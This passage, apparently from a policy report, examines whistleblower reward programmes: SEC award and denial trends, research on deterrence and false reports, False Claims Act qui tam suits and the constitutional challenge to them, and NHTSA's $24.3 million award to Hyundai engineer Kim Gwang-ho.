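Much of that recovery came after August, when Wang had counted only 27 winners and $88 million in awards. Nearly 90% of the money went to three people. Those figures imply an average of more than $3 million per winner, well above the year before, although Wang called the average a historic low. The typical award was small, however, since 14 of the 27 winners had received less than $500,000.

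Awards may shrink again because they depend on penalties. The SEC obtained orders for about $1.1 billion in fiscal 2026, down from about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025. The 2025 figure excludes one very large Ponzi case and money the SEC treated as paid in other proceedings. Even if tips had led to every 2026 case and the SEC collected every dollar, awards at the 30% maximum would total about $330 million.

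The SEC is also denying a larger share of claims. Law360 calculated that denials made up about 58% of the SEC's final orders on awards in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 67% in 2024. In 2025 the share was 83% through early September, with 84 denials and 17 awards. The SEC denied all 24 claims in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

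It is hard to tell from a denial whether a tip was true, because anyone can claim an award when the SEC posts a notice, including people whose tips had nothing to do with the case. People who gave true information can also be denied. In May 2025 the SEC turned down joint claimants because they had taken their information to the press before sending it to the agency, although in earlier years it had sometimes waived its requirements for such people. An engineer who spoke to a journalist first could now lose an award worth millions.

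Law360 suggests that the stricter approach may discourage people from coming forward. Stephen Kohn of the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, told Wang that large awards bring in senior executives. That is plausible, since executives have the most to lose, but the number of tips from ordinary users of the program rose in the year that awards fell to their lowest total since 2017. Potential tipsters may take longer to notice the change. The SEC also doesn't publish how many tips come from executives, so a fall in those could go unnoticed among thousands of complaints about cryptocurrency.

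### Whether companies misreport less

Nobody can count undiscovered fraud, so researchers compare companies that the awards affected more with companies they affected less. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found that after 2010 accounting fraud became less likely at companies newly exposed to whistleblower claims, relative to companies that were already exposed. The second group had shares held by the pension funds of states that already rewarded people for reporting fraud against the state. These companies could already face whistleblower claims under state law, so Dodd-Frank changed less for them.

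This is better evidence than a comparison of fraud before and after 2010, because the end of the financial crisis and the rest of Dodd-Frank affected both groups. It still relies on frauds that somebody found. Suppose 100 companies commit fraud and investigators catch 30% of them. If awards deter 20 of the companies and raise the chance of catching the others to 40%, the number of known frauds rises from 30 to 32, even though 20 fewer companies commit fraud. A study of known frauds is therefore more likely to understate deterrence than to overstate it, as long as awards make fraud easier to catch. The comparison could also mislead if companies that attract state pension funds were changing in other ways at the same time.

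*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Most of those cases began before the SEC paid awards, so they are better evidence that insiders' information is valuable than that paying for it is. Whistleblowers may also be more likely to report the worst frauds, which could explain some of the difference. Lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which has given insiders a share of the recovery for much longer, provide more direct evidence about the effect of paying whistleblowers.

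### Whether money invites false reports

*A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) models a government that wants to pay employees enough to report violations despite the risk to their careers, without tempting others to invent violations. A simplified version shows when this is possible. Let *R* be the award, *c* the expected cost to an employee of reporting, and *f* the expected punishment for lying. A true report has a chance *p* of earning the award and a false one has a chance *q*. An employee who cares only about money will report a real violation if *pR* is greater than *c*, and will invent one if *qR* is greater than *c* + *f*. An award attracts only true reports if it lies between *c*/*p* and (*c* + *f*)/*q*.

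Suppose reporting costs an employee $600,000 in lost earnings, and lying adds an expected punishment of $50,000. If investigators are good at telling true reports from false ones, a true report might have a 20% chance of earning an award and a false one 1%. Any award between $3 million and $65 million would then attract honest employees but not liars. If investigators can't tell the difference, and every report has a 10% chance, the range shrinks to between $6 million and $6.5 million. The size of the award therefore matters less than whether the people reading the tips understand them, so paying for tips about AI models is risky without staff who can read test logs.

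The SEC's program is fairly close to the favourable case. Tipsters sign under penalty of perjury, anyone who knowingly lies to the agency loses the right to an award, and the SEC pays only after it has won a case. To collect an award, a liar would have to deceive the investigators and then a court, or frighten the company into settling.

The model also suggests why people send useless tips. Someone who doesn't work for the accused company and sincerely believes a mistaken theory has no job to lose and needn't fear punishment for lying. For that person *c* and *f* are close to zero, so even a tiny chance of an award is enough reason to spend an hour writing a tip. The two people who sent 33,000 tips may fit this description, though they may not be after money. Barring such people from claiming awards wouldn't stop them from sending tips. The main harm from those tips is probably that they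 take up staff time that could go to better ones.

*An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy* (Heyes and Kapur, 2009) considers people who report for reasons other than money, such as to clear a guilty conscience, prevent harm to others or punish their employer. Someone with a guilty conscience may feel better just for having reported, while someone who wants to prevent harm will care whether the agency acts. How an agency should respond to tips, and how heavily it should punish the companies it catches, therefore depends on why people send them, and pursuing every tip as hard as possible isn't always best. An agency that only wants to know whether a tip is true shouldn't dismiss it because the tipster hates the company, since a person with a grudge may be the one who bothered to copy the documents.

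Protection from dismissal can attract false reports even when nobody pays for them. In *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played employers, employees and prosecutors. Employers could commit fraud or dismiss unproductive workers, employees could report fraud truthfully or falsely, and prosecutors decided whether to investigate. When employees could protect their jobs just by claiming to believe there was fraud, true reports increased, but so did false ones, because unproductive workers now had a reason to accuse their employer. The false reports made prosecutors less willing to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to fraud. These problems were smaller when protection required evidence of actual misconduct.

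The experiment gives some support to the fear of false reports, but people in it were tempted by the chance to keep a job rather than win an award. SEC awards already depend on facts, as the stricter protection did. However, the stricter rule would not protect an honest employee who turned out to be wrong. Even experts are often unsure about technical dangers, so the rule could silence many of the people a company most needs to hear from.

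### Whether awards empty the hotline or crowd out conscience

Companies that opposed the program predicted that employees would ignore internal hotlines and go straight to the SEC for the money. The best-known reply is that nearly 83% of employees who won awards had told their company first or believed it already knew. That figure dates from 2017, and the SEC's annual reports for fiscal 2024 and 2025 don't update it. The 2024 report shows that 62% of winners, or about 29 people, were insiders. If the older proportion still held, about 24 of them would have told their company first or believed it already knew. The 2025 report doesn't give the insiders' share.

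The 83% figure covers only people who won awards and doesn't show what employees would have done without awards, so it isn't enough to settle the question. The share of hotline reports about accounting fell after 2010, which is consistent with the companies' prediction but could have other explanations.

Awards could also improve hotlines. A manager risks little by ignoring an employee who has nowhere else to go, but has a good reason to reply if the employee can earn $3 million by writing to the SEC. The SEC can reduce an award if the tipster undermined the company's internal reporting system, but it didn't do so in fiscal 2024 or 2025. Either award winners rarely undermine these systems or the SEC seldom checks whether they did.

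Another worry is that rewards could deter employees who would have reported out of duty, if they expect colleagues to assume they did it for the money. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) tested this in a laboratory experiment in which breaking the law benefited a firm at the expense of the public. Employees could report the violation, and the experiment varied whether they received a reward and whether other participants could express approval or disapproval. Rewards made reporting substantially more common and did little to weaken the desire for approval. The prospect of being judged increased reporting when the public knew how much harm the violation did, but reduced it when the public didn't know.

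That last result is relevant to dangers that few outsiders understand. If most people can't see why a missing test result matters, the engineer who reports it may look disloyal instead of brave, and money might then partly replace public approval as a reason to report. But the stakes in a laboratory experiment are small, and no participant has to find another job in the same industry afterwards.

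In *The Incentives Matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) asked more than 2,000 employees how they would respond to misconduct under different legal rules. When people already felt strongly that the conduct was wrong, a small reward could make them less willing to report it than no reward. Larger sums worked better, as did rewards for reporting conduct that didn't outrage people. The employees were answering a survey rather than making decisions with consequences, but their answers suggest that a token bonus for reporting a serious danger could be worse than no bonus.

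### The British case against awards

In 2013, after a series of banking scandals, a parliamentary commission asked Britain's financial regulators to study the American programs. In *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority advised against copying the programs.

They had seen no evidence that awards produced more or better reports. They also said that awards would help only the few people whose information led to a penalty and would do nothing to protect everyone else. A program would need a complex and expensive office, and it might weaken companies' own reporting channels. People might entrap colleagues, report rumours for profit, or delay reporting wrongdoing to get a larger award. Defence lawyers could tell a court that a witness stood to gain from a conviction, and the public might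 object to paying people for what they ought to do anyway.

The regulators were right that few people benefit. Someone who sends the SEC a true tip usually gets no money, and any protection has to come from a separate law. The point about witnesses is also fair, because a larger award makes it easier to attack the credibility of a witness who might receive it.

Some of the other objections look weaker now. Berger and Lee's results appeared eight years after the regulators wrote that there was no evidence. The cost also seems modest. In fiscal 2024 about 30 people, including contractors, worked in the SEC's whistleblower office, although other staff sort the tips and investigate them. The SEC cuts awards for delay, which reduces the gain from waiting but doesn't remove it. A person who waits while a fraud doubles in size and then loses a quarter of the award still gets more than they would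 have by reporting earlier.

Britain first tried to improve internal channels. Since 2016, regulators have required large banks and insurers to give a senior director responsibility for whistleblowing and to tell staff they can go directly to the regulators. Other British authorities then moved towards payment. In 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority raised its maximum reward for information about cartels from £100,000 to £250,000. Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, called for paying whistleblowers in 2024. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* mentions a 2024 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, which found that awards increase the volume of reports.

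The tax authority, HMRC, went furthest in November 2025, when it introduced a scheme modelled on the American ones. It pays 15 to 30% of the extra tax collected if a tip brings in at least £1.5 million, so someone whose tip brings in £2 million could receive £300,000 to £600,000. Under their 2014 policy, the financial regulators would pay nothing for a tip about a bank fraud of the same size.

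## Lawsuits by insiders under the US False Claims Act

Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows that a company has cheated the government out of money can sue on the government's behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, and continue alone if the government declines to join. An SEC tipster can do very little if the agency decides not to pursue a tip. Congress passed the act in 1863, when it suspected suppliers of defrauding the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986 after abuses by defence contractors.

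The act punishes companies for knowingly making false claims for government money, not for creating dangers. The engineer who found the missing test result would need evidence that the company knowingly used the incomplete safety report to get an agency to pay for the model. Many AI harms would involve no government payment, so there would be no recovered money for an insider to share.

### From a sealed complaint to a payment

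The insider, nearly always with a lawyer, files a complaint in federal court. The court keeps it under seal, so the government can see it but the public and the accused company can't. This lets the Justice Department investigate without alerting the company. The court can dismiss the case if the insider discusses it publicly.

The Justice Department has 60 days to investigate with the agency that paid the money, but it can ask the court for six more months at a time. Most cases stay sealed for about two years (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*).

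The department then decides whether to join the case and take the lead, which it does about a quarter of the time. If it declines, the insider can continue alone. Either way, the company now receives the complaint and must answer it. This stage lasts another 1.3 years on average, and the company can offer to settle at any point.

A successful insider receives 15 to 25% of the money if the department joined the lawsuit and 25 to 30% if it declined. Suppose an agency lost $4 million by buying the engineer's model. The company would owe three times that, or $12 million, plus a penalty for each false claim. Excluding penalties, the engineer would get $1.8 million to $3 million with the department's help and $3 million to $3.6 million without it. The larger share does little to make up for losing the department's investigators and lawyers. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers'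 Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, observed that people who went on alone rarely recovered much.

### The record year of 2025

Whistleblowers filed 1,297 qui tam suits in fiscal 2025, breaking the record of 980 set the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The government opened another 401 investigations itself, so whistleblowers started 76% of the new matters. Settlements and judgments totaled more than $6.8 billion, including over $5.3 billion (78%) from qui tam suits. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the total.

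These proportions are closer to a surfacing share than anything the SEC publishes. But a new suit is only an accusation, and a few very large cases account for most of the money. Some of the people who sue also aren't insiders. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* reports that nearly all of the growth in suits was outside health care and defence. The coalition, which campaigns for the act, thinks the department attributes the growth to "data miners" who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud. The record number of suits therefore doesn't show that more employees are coming forward.

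Cases that the department had declined to join produced $2.29 billion, or 43% of the qui tam total, and cases it had joined produced about $3.05 billion. However, $1.9 billion of the money from declined cases consisted of two judgments, against the drug maker Janssen and the pharmacy business CVS Caremark, which both companies had appealed. Without those judgments, declined cases would have produced about $0.4 billion, or 12% of the remaining total.

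Whistleblowers received about $330 million, or 6% of the qui tam total, even though the law entitles most successful ones to at least 15%. This is partly because they get nothing from a judgment while the company is appealing. Without the two large judgments, their share rises to just under 10%, which is still below 15%, so other whistleblowers were presumably also waiting to be paid.

### What a declined or dismissed case shows

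The Justice Department declines about three quarters of qui tam suits, and some of the accusations it declines to pursue may be true. It may think an accusation is too hard to prove or too small to justify the work, or it may be short of staff. Kesselheim and colleagues mention that in 2009 it had a backlog of nearly a thousand health care cases. The department also declined the Janssen case, in which a jury later awarded more than $1.6 billion.

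The Justice Department's decision not to join a case is some evidence that the case is weak, because the department can demand a company's records and has usually had two years to study them by then. Almost all the cases it joins end in a settlement or a judgment against the company. This is partly because the department's involvement helps them succeed, so their success rate exaggerates how much stronger they were to begin with.

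Courts also dismiss suits for reasons unrelated to whether the accusation is true. If the engineer and a colleague sue separately over the same missing result, the court can dismiss the second suit. It can also dismiss a suit that repeats public information or a case the government is already pursuing. A settlement doesn't prove that an accusation was true either, since a company may pay to end an expensive case.

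Fewer than 30% of the suits whose court papers Dey and colleagues obtained ended in a settlement. They thought this suggests that most suits lack merit "or sufficiently strong evidence", though a suit without strong evidence may still have merit. The settlement rate was 27% for employees, 15% for customers and 13% for contractors, probably because employees could see more of what went on. The study could not include about 2,500 suits from the same years because they were still under seal.

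### Who revealed 216 corporate frauds

Dyck and colleagues studied large corporate frauds of all kinds, not only those against the government. They compared an industry where employees can often sue for a share of the money recovered with industries where they usually can't. Employees had revealed 19% of the frauds in the study's 2007 draft, which differs somewhat from the final version published in 2010.

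The researchers began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept the 501 against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed cases that courts had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and several kinds of cases that didn't concern fraud by the company's own management. This left 216 cases. The frauds are alleged, because companies almost always settle such suits without admitting wrongdoing.

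They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had set events in motion. For Enron, the study credits the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, which exposed the problem first, rather than Sherron Watkins, whom the media called the Enron whistleblower.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. Some of those may have started with an employee's report to a supervisor or hotline, which the study doesn't trace. The other 152 came to light as follows:

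| Revealed by | All 152 cases | Health care (17) | Other industries (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 (17%) | 7 (41%) | 19 (14%) |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 (14%) | 0 | 22 (16%) |
| Financial analysts | 21 (14%) | 1 (6%) | 20 (15%) |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 (13%) | 3 (18%) | 17 (13%) |
| Media | 20 (13%) | 3 (18%) | 17 (13%) |
| Auditors | 16 (11%) | 2 (12%) | 14 (10%) |
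| SEC | 10 (7%) | 0 | 10 (7%) |
| Clients or competitors | 7 (5%) | 0 | 7 (5%) |
| Shareholders | 5 (3%) | 1 (6%) | 4 (3%) |
| Law firms | 5 (3%) | 0 | 5 (4%) |

Employees revealed more of these frauds than any other group, but their share falls to 12% if the 64 frauds that companies themselves revealed are included. Giving more weight to frauds with larger penalties raises the media's share to 24% but hardly changes the employees' share.

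Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14% elsewhere. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to financial rewards. They tested two other explanations and found that neither accounted for it: employees might speak up more in all regulated industries, or health care companies might have fewer layers of management, letting staff see more of what executives do.

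The result still depends on very few people. If employees had revealed five of the 17 health care frauds instead of seven, their share would have been 29%, and chance could plausibly explain the difference from other industries. The study lists every employee whistleblower, and seven of the cases involve companies that are recognisably in health care. Whistleblowers filed qui tam suits in four of these cases, and one person was responsible for two of the four. The list gives no sign of a reward in the other three, in which an executive at HealthSouth feared prosecution, doctors at PhyCor wanted better working conditions, and an unnamed employee exposed Tenet. If people other than employees had revealed the four frauds with qui tam suits, the employees' share would have been three of 17 (18%), close to the figure elsewhere. All the qui tam suits on the list were against health care companies,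 which fits the idea that money mattered, but there were only four such cases.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of money from other differences between health care and other industries. A nurse or billing clerk may recognise a false bill more easily than an accountant recognises a false profit forecast, and may worry more about patients than about shareholders. The False Claims Act also gives employees a right to sue and lawyers a reason to look for clients. However, the comparison group includes defence contractors, whose employees can also file qui tam suits, which would make the effect of money look smaller than it is.

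Dyck and colleagues also argue that rewards didn't produce more frivolous suits. They counted 13 of the 30 original health care cases as frivolous (43%, although their table prints 37%), compared with 272 of 471 elsewhere (58%). But these were shareholder suits, and an employee's baseless qui tam suit wouldn't necessarily appear in the data, so the test provides little evidence about false reports by people seeking awards.

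The study offers some evidence that legal protection does less than money to encourage whistleblowing. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act strengthened protection for whistleblowers in 2002, the share of frauds revealed by employees fell from 18% to 13%. However, the 13% figure rests on only five cases, and auditors were revealing many more frauds by then, which reduced everyone else's share.

### When courts made awards larger

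Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 suits and had a better way to isolate the effect of money. American appeals courts each cover one region, and three of them issued rulings that increased what whistleblowers could expect to win there. In 1994 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the Justice Department couldn't block a settlement in a case it had declined to join. In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let whistleblowers recover more than they had asked for in their first complaint. In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss. The researchers compared changes in these regions with changes elsewhere between 1994 and 2012.

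After the rulings, courts in the affected regions received 6.9% more suits. The department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average suit. The proportion of suits it joined and the proportion that settled each rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of about 18%. If larger awards had mainly attracted baseless accusations, investigation time and both proportions should have fallen.

As a rough illustration, a region with 100 suits a year, of which 18.5 settle, would have about 107 after a ruling, of which 23 would settle. Settlements would rise by four or five, and failed suits by only two or three.

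Some of that improvement may come from the rulings themselves. Once the department could no longer block settlements in cases it had declined to join, it had more reason to join cases and prevent bad deals. Companies facing larger penalties also had more reason to settle weak cases. The researchers found smaller effects on suits that the department brought without a whistleblower, which makes a general change in its behaviour a less likely explanation. But with only three rulings, one unusual region could strongly affect the results.

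The study shows less about what happens when awards become harder to win. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit ruled that triple damages could be unconstitutionally excessive fines, which made suits there less attractive. The researchers used that ruling only to mark the end of the region's period of higher awards, and didn't measure whether the number of suits then fell.

Larger awards didn't make employees who sued less likely to have told their employer first. The plausible change ranged from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3, so a large drop is unlikely. This is stronger evidence than the SEC's 83% figure because it shows how employees responded when awards changed. It still covers only people who eventually sued, so it leaves out employees who would once have settled the matter inside the company.

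Slightly more than half of the employees, 897 people, had reported internally before suing. Most had gone to their supervisor or to top management, and only 2 to 4% had used a hotline. Companies may have resolved the problems reported to hotlines before anyone sued, or employees may not have had a working hotline. By the employees' accounts, companies ignored 60% of the reports, tried to cover up 10% and investigated 6%. Companies fired 37% of the employees, harassed 16% and threatened 10%. About a fifth described no retaliation.

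The researchers compared 86 whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and rank at the same companies. In later years, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7 to 9% lower than in their colleagues' neighbourhoods, a difference of up to $6,500 a year. Neighbourhood income is a crude measure of pay, since people don't always move when their income changes. The researchers found no increase in divorces, criminal records or traffic violations, but they had no access to medical records.

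One estimate of the average whistleblower's expected award is $140,000, based on multiplying an 18.5% chance of settlement by an average settlement of $3.8 million and a 20% share. This looks too low. The $3.8 million average already includes the many years in which a court had no settlements, so multiplying it by the chance of settlement counts failure twice. Dividing the $18.3 billion in settlements by all 5,138 suits gives about $3.6 million per suit, and 20% of that is about $710,000, before legal fees, taxes and any split between several whistleblowers. Neither award figure is typical, since most people who sue receive nothing.

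### What drug-industry whistleblowers went through

Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 whistleblowers from 17 cases that drug companies had settled between 2001 and early 2009. The accusations included inflating prices, bribing doctors and marketing drugs for unapproved uses. Twenty-two of the whistleblowers had worked for the companies they accused.

Eighteen of those 22 had first tried to fix the problem internally, some by going to the chief executive. Managers told four of them that the conduct was legal, and told 12 to drop their complaints and do as instructed. Only six of the 26 whistleblowers had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others filed after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because friends or family encouraged them to sue.

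All 26 people whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed said that the award hadn't motivated them to take part in the lawsuits. Eleven cited their integrity, seven cited public safety and seven wanted to bring wrongdoers to justice, while five feared being blamed themselves. There is reason to doubt these answers because, as Kesselheim and colleagues acknowledge, people tend to give interviewers the more admirable motive. Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies, also doubted them, citing Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from drug-industry settlements in a single month. But Ven-a-Care was a business with no job to lose, so its case is weak evidence about employees.

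The interviews don't necessarily conflict with the finding that larger awards bring more suits, because larger awards could have that effect even if no employee cared about the money. An employee who wants to stop a dangerous practice still needs a lawyer for years, and the prospect of a large award makes a lawyer more willing to take the case.

Most of the whistleblowers also helped with the investigations by copying documents or secretly recording colleagues. One estimated spending 30 hours a week on the case in its first few years. The cases took an average of 4.9 years.

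Eighteen of the 22 insiders described pressure from their companies, ranging from silent colleagues and impossible sales territories to threats, bribes and dismissal. At least eight suffered severe financial losses, and one lost two houses, several cars and a retirement fund. Six reported divorce, severe marital strain or other family conflict. Thirteen had health problems they linked to stress, including panic attacks, insomnia, migraines and shingles. The four outsiders reported nothing similar.

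Eighteen of 22 is 82%. Dyck and colleagues also found that 82% of the employees whose names they knew had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed, and the court papers that Dey and colleagues read imply about 80%. All three studies, like Beri and Baker's sample, leave out employees whose companies fixed the problem, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Dyck and colleagues also didn't know what happened to the employees who hid their identities, who were 37% of the total according to the body of their paper and 45% according to its introduction.

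The median payment to the drug-industry whistleblowers was $3 million after tax and legal fees. Most of them still thought it small compared with the time they had spent and the damage to their careers. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the industry. Even so, 22 of the 26 whistleblowers felt that their actions were important. Everyone in the study had won with the department's help, so people who lost both their careers and their cases would probably report worse experiences.

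### The constitutional challenge

Qui tam suits differ from SEC tips mainly in that a private person can press the government's claim, and a court case now threatens that feature. In 2019 a family doctor named Zafirov sued her employer and several other health care companies, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds FCA's Qui Tam Provisions Against Appointments Clause Challenge*. In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle ruled for the companies, holding that anyone who sues for the United States acts as one of its officers and that the Constitution requires officers to be formally appointed. No court had struck down the qui tam provisions before, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*.

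The Eleventh Circuit overturned her ruling on 1 September 2026. It held that whistleblowers aren't officers because they don't hold a continuing position. Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports that four other appeals courts had already rejected the challenge, and that qui tam suits in the region continue as before.

The dispute isn't over, because the appeals court told Mizelle to consider two remaining arguments: that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that it makes the president responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out. Under either argument, Congress couldn't let a private person enforce the government's rights without enough presidential control. Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have expressed doubts about qui tam suits.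 Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* notes that in March 2026 the Third Circuit heard the appeal over the $1.64 billion award. That case raises the same questions. A ruling against qui tam suits wouldn't necessarily affect awards like the SEC's, because the government brings those cases itself and only pays the tipster afterwards.

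## The Hyundai engineer who reported engine defects

The False Claims Act covers fraud against the government, so it usually offers nothing to an employee who knows that a car engine can seize on the motorway. In December 2015, Congress created a separate award for such employees in the Motor Vehicle Safety Whistleblower Act. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, runs the program. The program's first award, of $24.3 million, went to Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai in South Korea.

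### What Kim found

Kim joined Hyundai in 1991 and worked on engine testing and planning, according to a profile in the Taipei Times (2017). In 2015 he moved to the quality strategy team, which decides on recalls.

Hyundai was then having trouble with its Theta II engine. A worn bearing could break a connecting rod, which links a piston to the crankshaft, and the car would lose power while moving. In the worst cases, the broken parts punctured the engine block, oil leaked out and the car caught fire.

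NHTSA already knew about the stalling and had raised it with Hyundai in June 2015, more than a year before it met Kim. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its 2020 settlement with Hyundai, quotes the company's account of what followed. Hyundai didn't at first consider the stalling a safety problem, because most drivers heard a knocking noise or saw a warning light and took the car in for repair. NHTSA's investigators worried about stalls at higher speeds. That September, Hyundai recalled about half a million Sonatas from the 2011 and 2012 model years. It blamed metal debris left in the crankshaft and said its Alabama factory had improved the cleaning process in April 2012.

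Kim thought the problem was bigger. Citing a report his team had written for management, he said that the engine's design was also at fault, that more models were affected, including cars sold in South Korea, and that Hyundai knew this. If he was right, Hyundai would have to fix the engines in all the affected cars, at much greater expense. Hyundai denied his allegations.

In its *Whistleblower Award Determination*, the order granting Kim's award, NHTSA found that he first took his concerns to others at Hyundai and "was rebuffed". The order doesn't record whom he told or whether he used a hotline.

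### Dismissal, recalls and penalties

In August 2016 Kim flew to Washington and gave NHTSA 250 pages of internal documents about the engine and nine other suspected faults. He later shared his concerns with South Korean regulators and journalists.

Hyundai fired Kim that November, accusing him of leaking trade secrets to the media. The company also obtained a court injunction that kept reporters from seeing the quality team's report. A South Korean government body ruled for Kim under the country's whistleblower protection laws. Hyundai reinstated him but filed a complaint disputing the decision. In 2017, Kim told his interviewer that nobody else in the country's car industry would follow him. "There are just too many things to lose," he said. By the time he received the award, he no longer worked for Hyundai.

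Hyundai said it punished the engineer for a leak, not for reporting a safety problem. But employees can rarely prove a technical claim without taking documents, so employers can often describe retaliation as punishment for a leak.

On 31 March 2017, Hyundai recalled Sonatas and Santa Fe Sports from the 2013 and 2014 model years, and its sister company Kia recalled cars with similar engines. In May, South Korea's transport ministry ordered the two companies to recall 240,000 vehicles over defects that Kim had reported. This was the first compulsory recall the ministry had imposed on Hyundai, which had resisted a request to recall the vehicles voluntarily, according to Fortune's *Hyundai and Kia Will Recall 240,000 Vehicles After Whistleblower Complaint* (2017). The ministry also asked prosecutors to investigate.

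On 18 May 2017, NHTSA opened investigations into whether Hyundai and Kia had recalled their cars too late and whether the recalls covered enough of them. The companies settled on 23 November 2020, agreeing to penalties of $140 million for Hyundai and $70 million for Kia. NHTSA said they had delayed recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles and had given it inaccurate information. Hyundai disagreed, and because it settled, no court ruled on the dispute.

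NHTSA called Kim's information "a primary impetus" for its investigations and crucial to the settlements. His effect on the American recalls is less certain. Hyundai announced the March 2017 recall before NHTSA opened its formal investigation, and attributed it to a rise in engine claims and to further discussions. A calculation of surfacing shares could credit Kim with revealing how many models had the problem and how long the companies had known, but it shouldn't credit him with revealing that the engines stalled.

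### How NHTSA calculated the award

Like the SEC, NHTSA can pay 10 to 30% of the money collected. It gave Kim the full 30%, but the government had collected much less than the $210 million in penalties.

| Part of the penalty | Hyundai | Kia | Total | Kim's award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid in cash in January 2021 | $54 million | $27 million | $81 million | $24.3 million (30%) |
| To be spent on safety improvements | $40 million | $16 million | $56 million | 30% of any part later paid to the government |
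| Due only after further violations | $46 million | $27 million | $73 million | Decision postponed |

Kim asked for $41.1 million, which is 30% of the amounts in the first two rows, plus 30% of any deferred penalties that came due. NHTSA refused because $41.1 million would have been about 51% of the cash collected. It postponed the decision on the deferred penalties because a different whistleblower might reveal the violations that triggered them.

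A settlement that makes a company spend money on safety therefore reduces the whistleblower's award. Had Hyundai and Kia paid that $56 million in cash, Kim could have received another $16.8 million. Lawyers for whistleblowers object that this returns money to the wrongdoer, while NHTSA says it helps ensure that companies keep obeying the law. Hyundai had to spend $25 million on an American laboratory for testing and dismantling cars, and $15 million on better ways to use its data to detect defects. Drivers probably benefit more from that spending than from a larger cash penalty, but it comes partly at the expense of a whistleblower who has lost a career.

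### Who qualifies, and when they must tell the company first

Only current and former employees and contractors of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealerships can receive an award. An independent engineer who found the same fault by taking apart a Hyundai would get nothing, whereas the SEC can pay outsiders. The information must be original and concern a defect or violation likely to create an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury. It must also lead to a case in which the government collects more than $1 million. NHTSA can refuse to pay even when a tip meets every condition. It must refuse if someone else had already reported the same facts or if the whistleblower knowingly lied.

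The SEC encourages employees to report internally first, but the car-safety law can make it a condition of payment. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower incentives and protections*, the condition applies if the company has an internal reporting channel that protects employees from retaliation. An employee must then use it, or try to, before receiving an award. There are exceptions for employees who reasonably believe that:

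- an internal report would lead to retaliation
- someone has already reported the problem internally
- the company is already investigating it
- the company already knows about it.

NHTSA can also waive the condition for good cause.

The last exception in the list would cover many cases of concealment. Kim's main evidence was a report that his own team had given to management, so Hyundai knew what was in it. The AI engineer who found the missing test result would be in a similar position, since somebody at the company chose to leave it out. The condition matters more to an employee who discovers a danger through their own analysis and hasn't yet told anyone.

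Such an employee has to guess whether NHTSA will later agree that their fear of retaliation was reasonable. However, a separate law gives car-industry employees who report a defect only to their employer the protection that Paul Somers lacked under Dodd-Frank. They can complain to the Labor Department if the employer retaliates.

### Hyundai's objections to the final rule

Congress told NHTSA to write detailed rules within 18 months, by June 2017. NHTSA proposed them in 2023 and published the final version in the Federal Register (2024) in December 2024, seven and a half years late. It could pay Kim in 2021 only because Congress had allowed awards before the rules were ready. The rule took effect on 16 January 2025, but the agency announced in *Implementing the Whistleblower Provisions of the Vehicle Safety Act* (2025) that it wouldn't enforce the rule until 20 March, so that the new administration's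 officials could review it.

In its comments on the proposal, Hyundai asked NHTSA to require employees to report problems internally in every case and to wait a set period before contacting the agency, so that the manufacturer could assess the problem and issue a recall if necessary. NHTSA replied that a manufacturer can act just as quickly when the agency also knows about the problem.

Hyundai also wanted to deny awards to people whom foreign courts had convicted or found to have obtained their information illegally. Hyundai had accused Kim in South Korea of leaking trade secrets, so such a rule could have let a court there decide whether someone like him received an American award. NHTSA limited both exclusions to decisions by American courts, partly because legal uncertainty could discourage whistleblowers.

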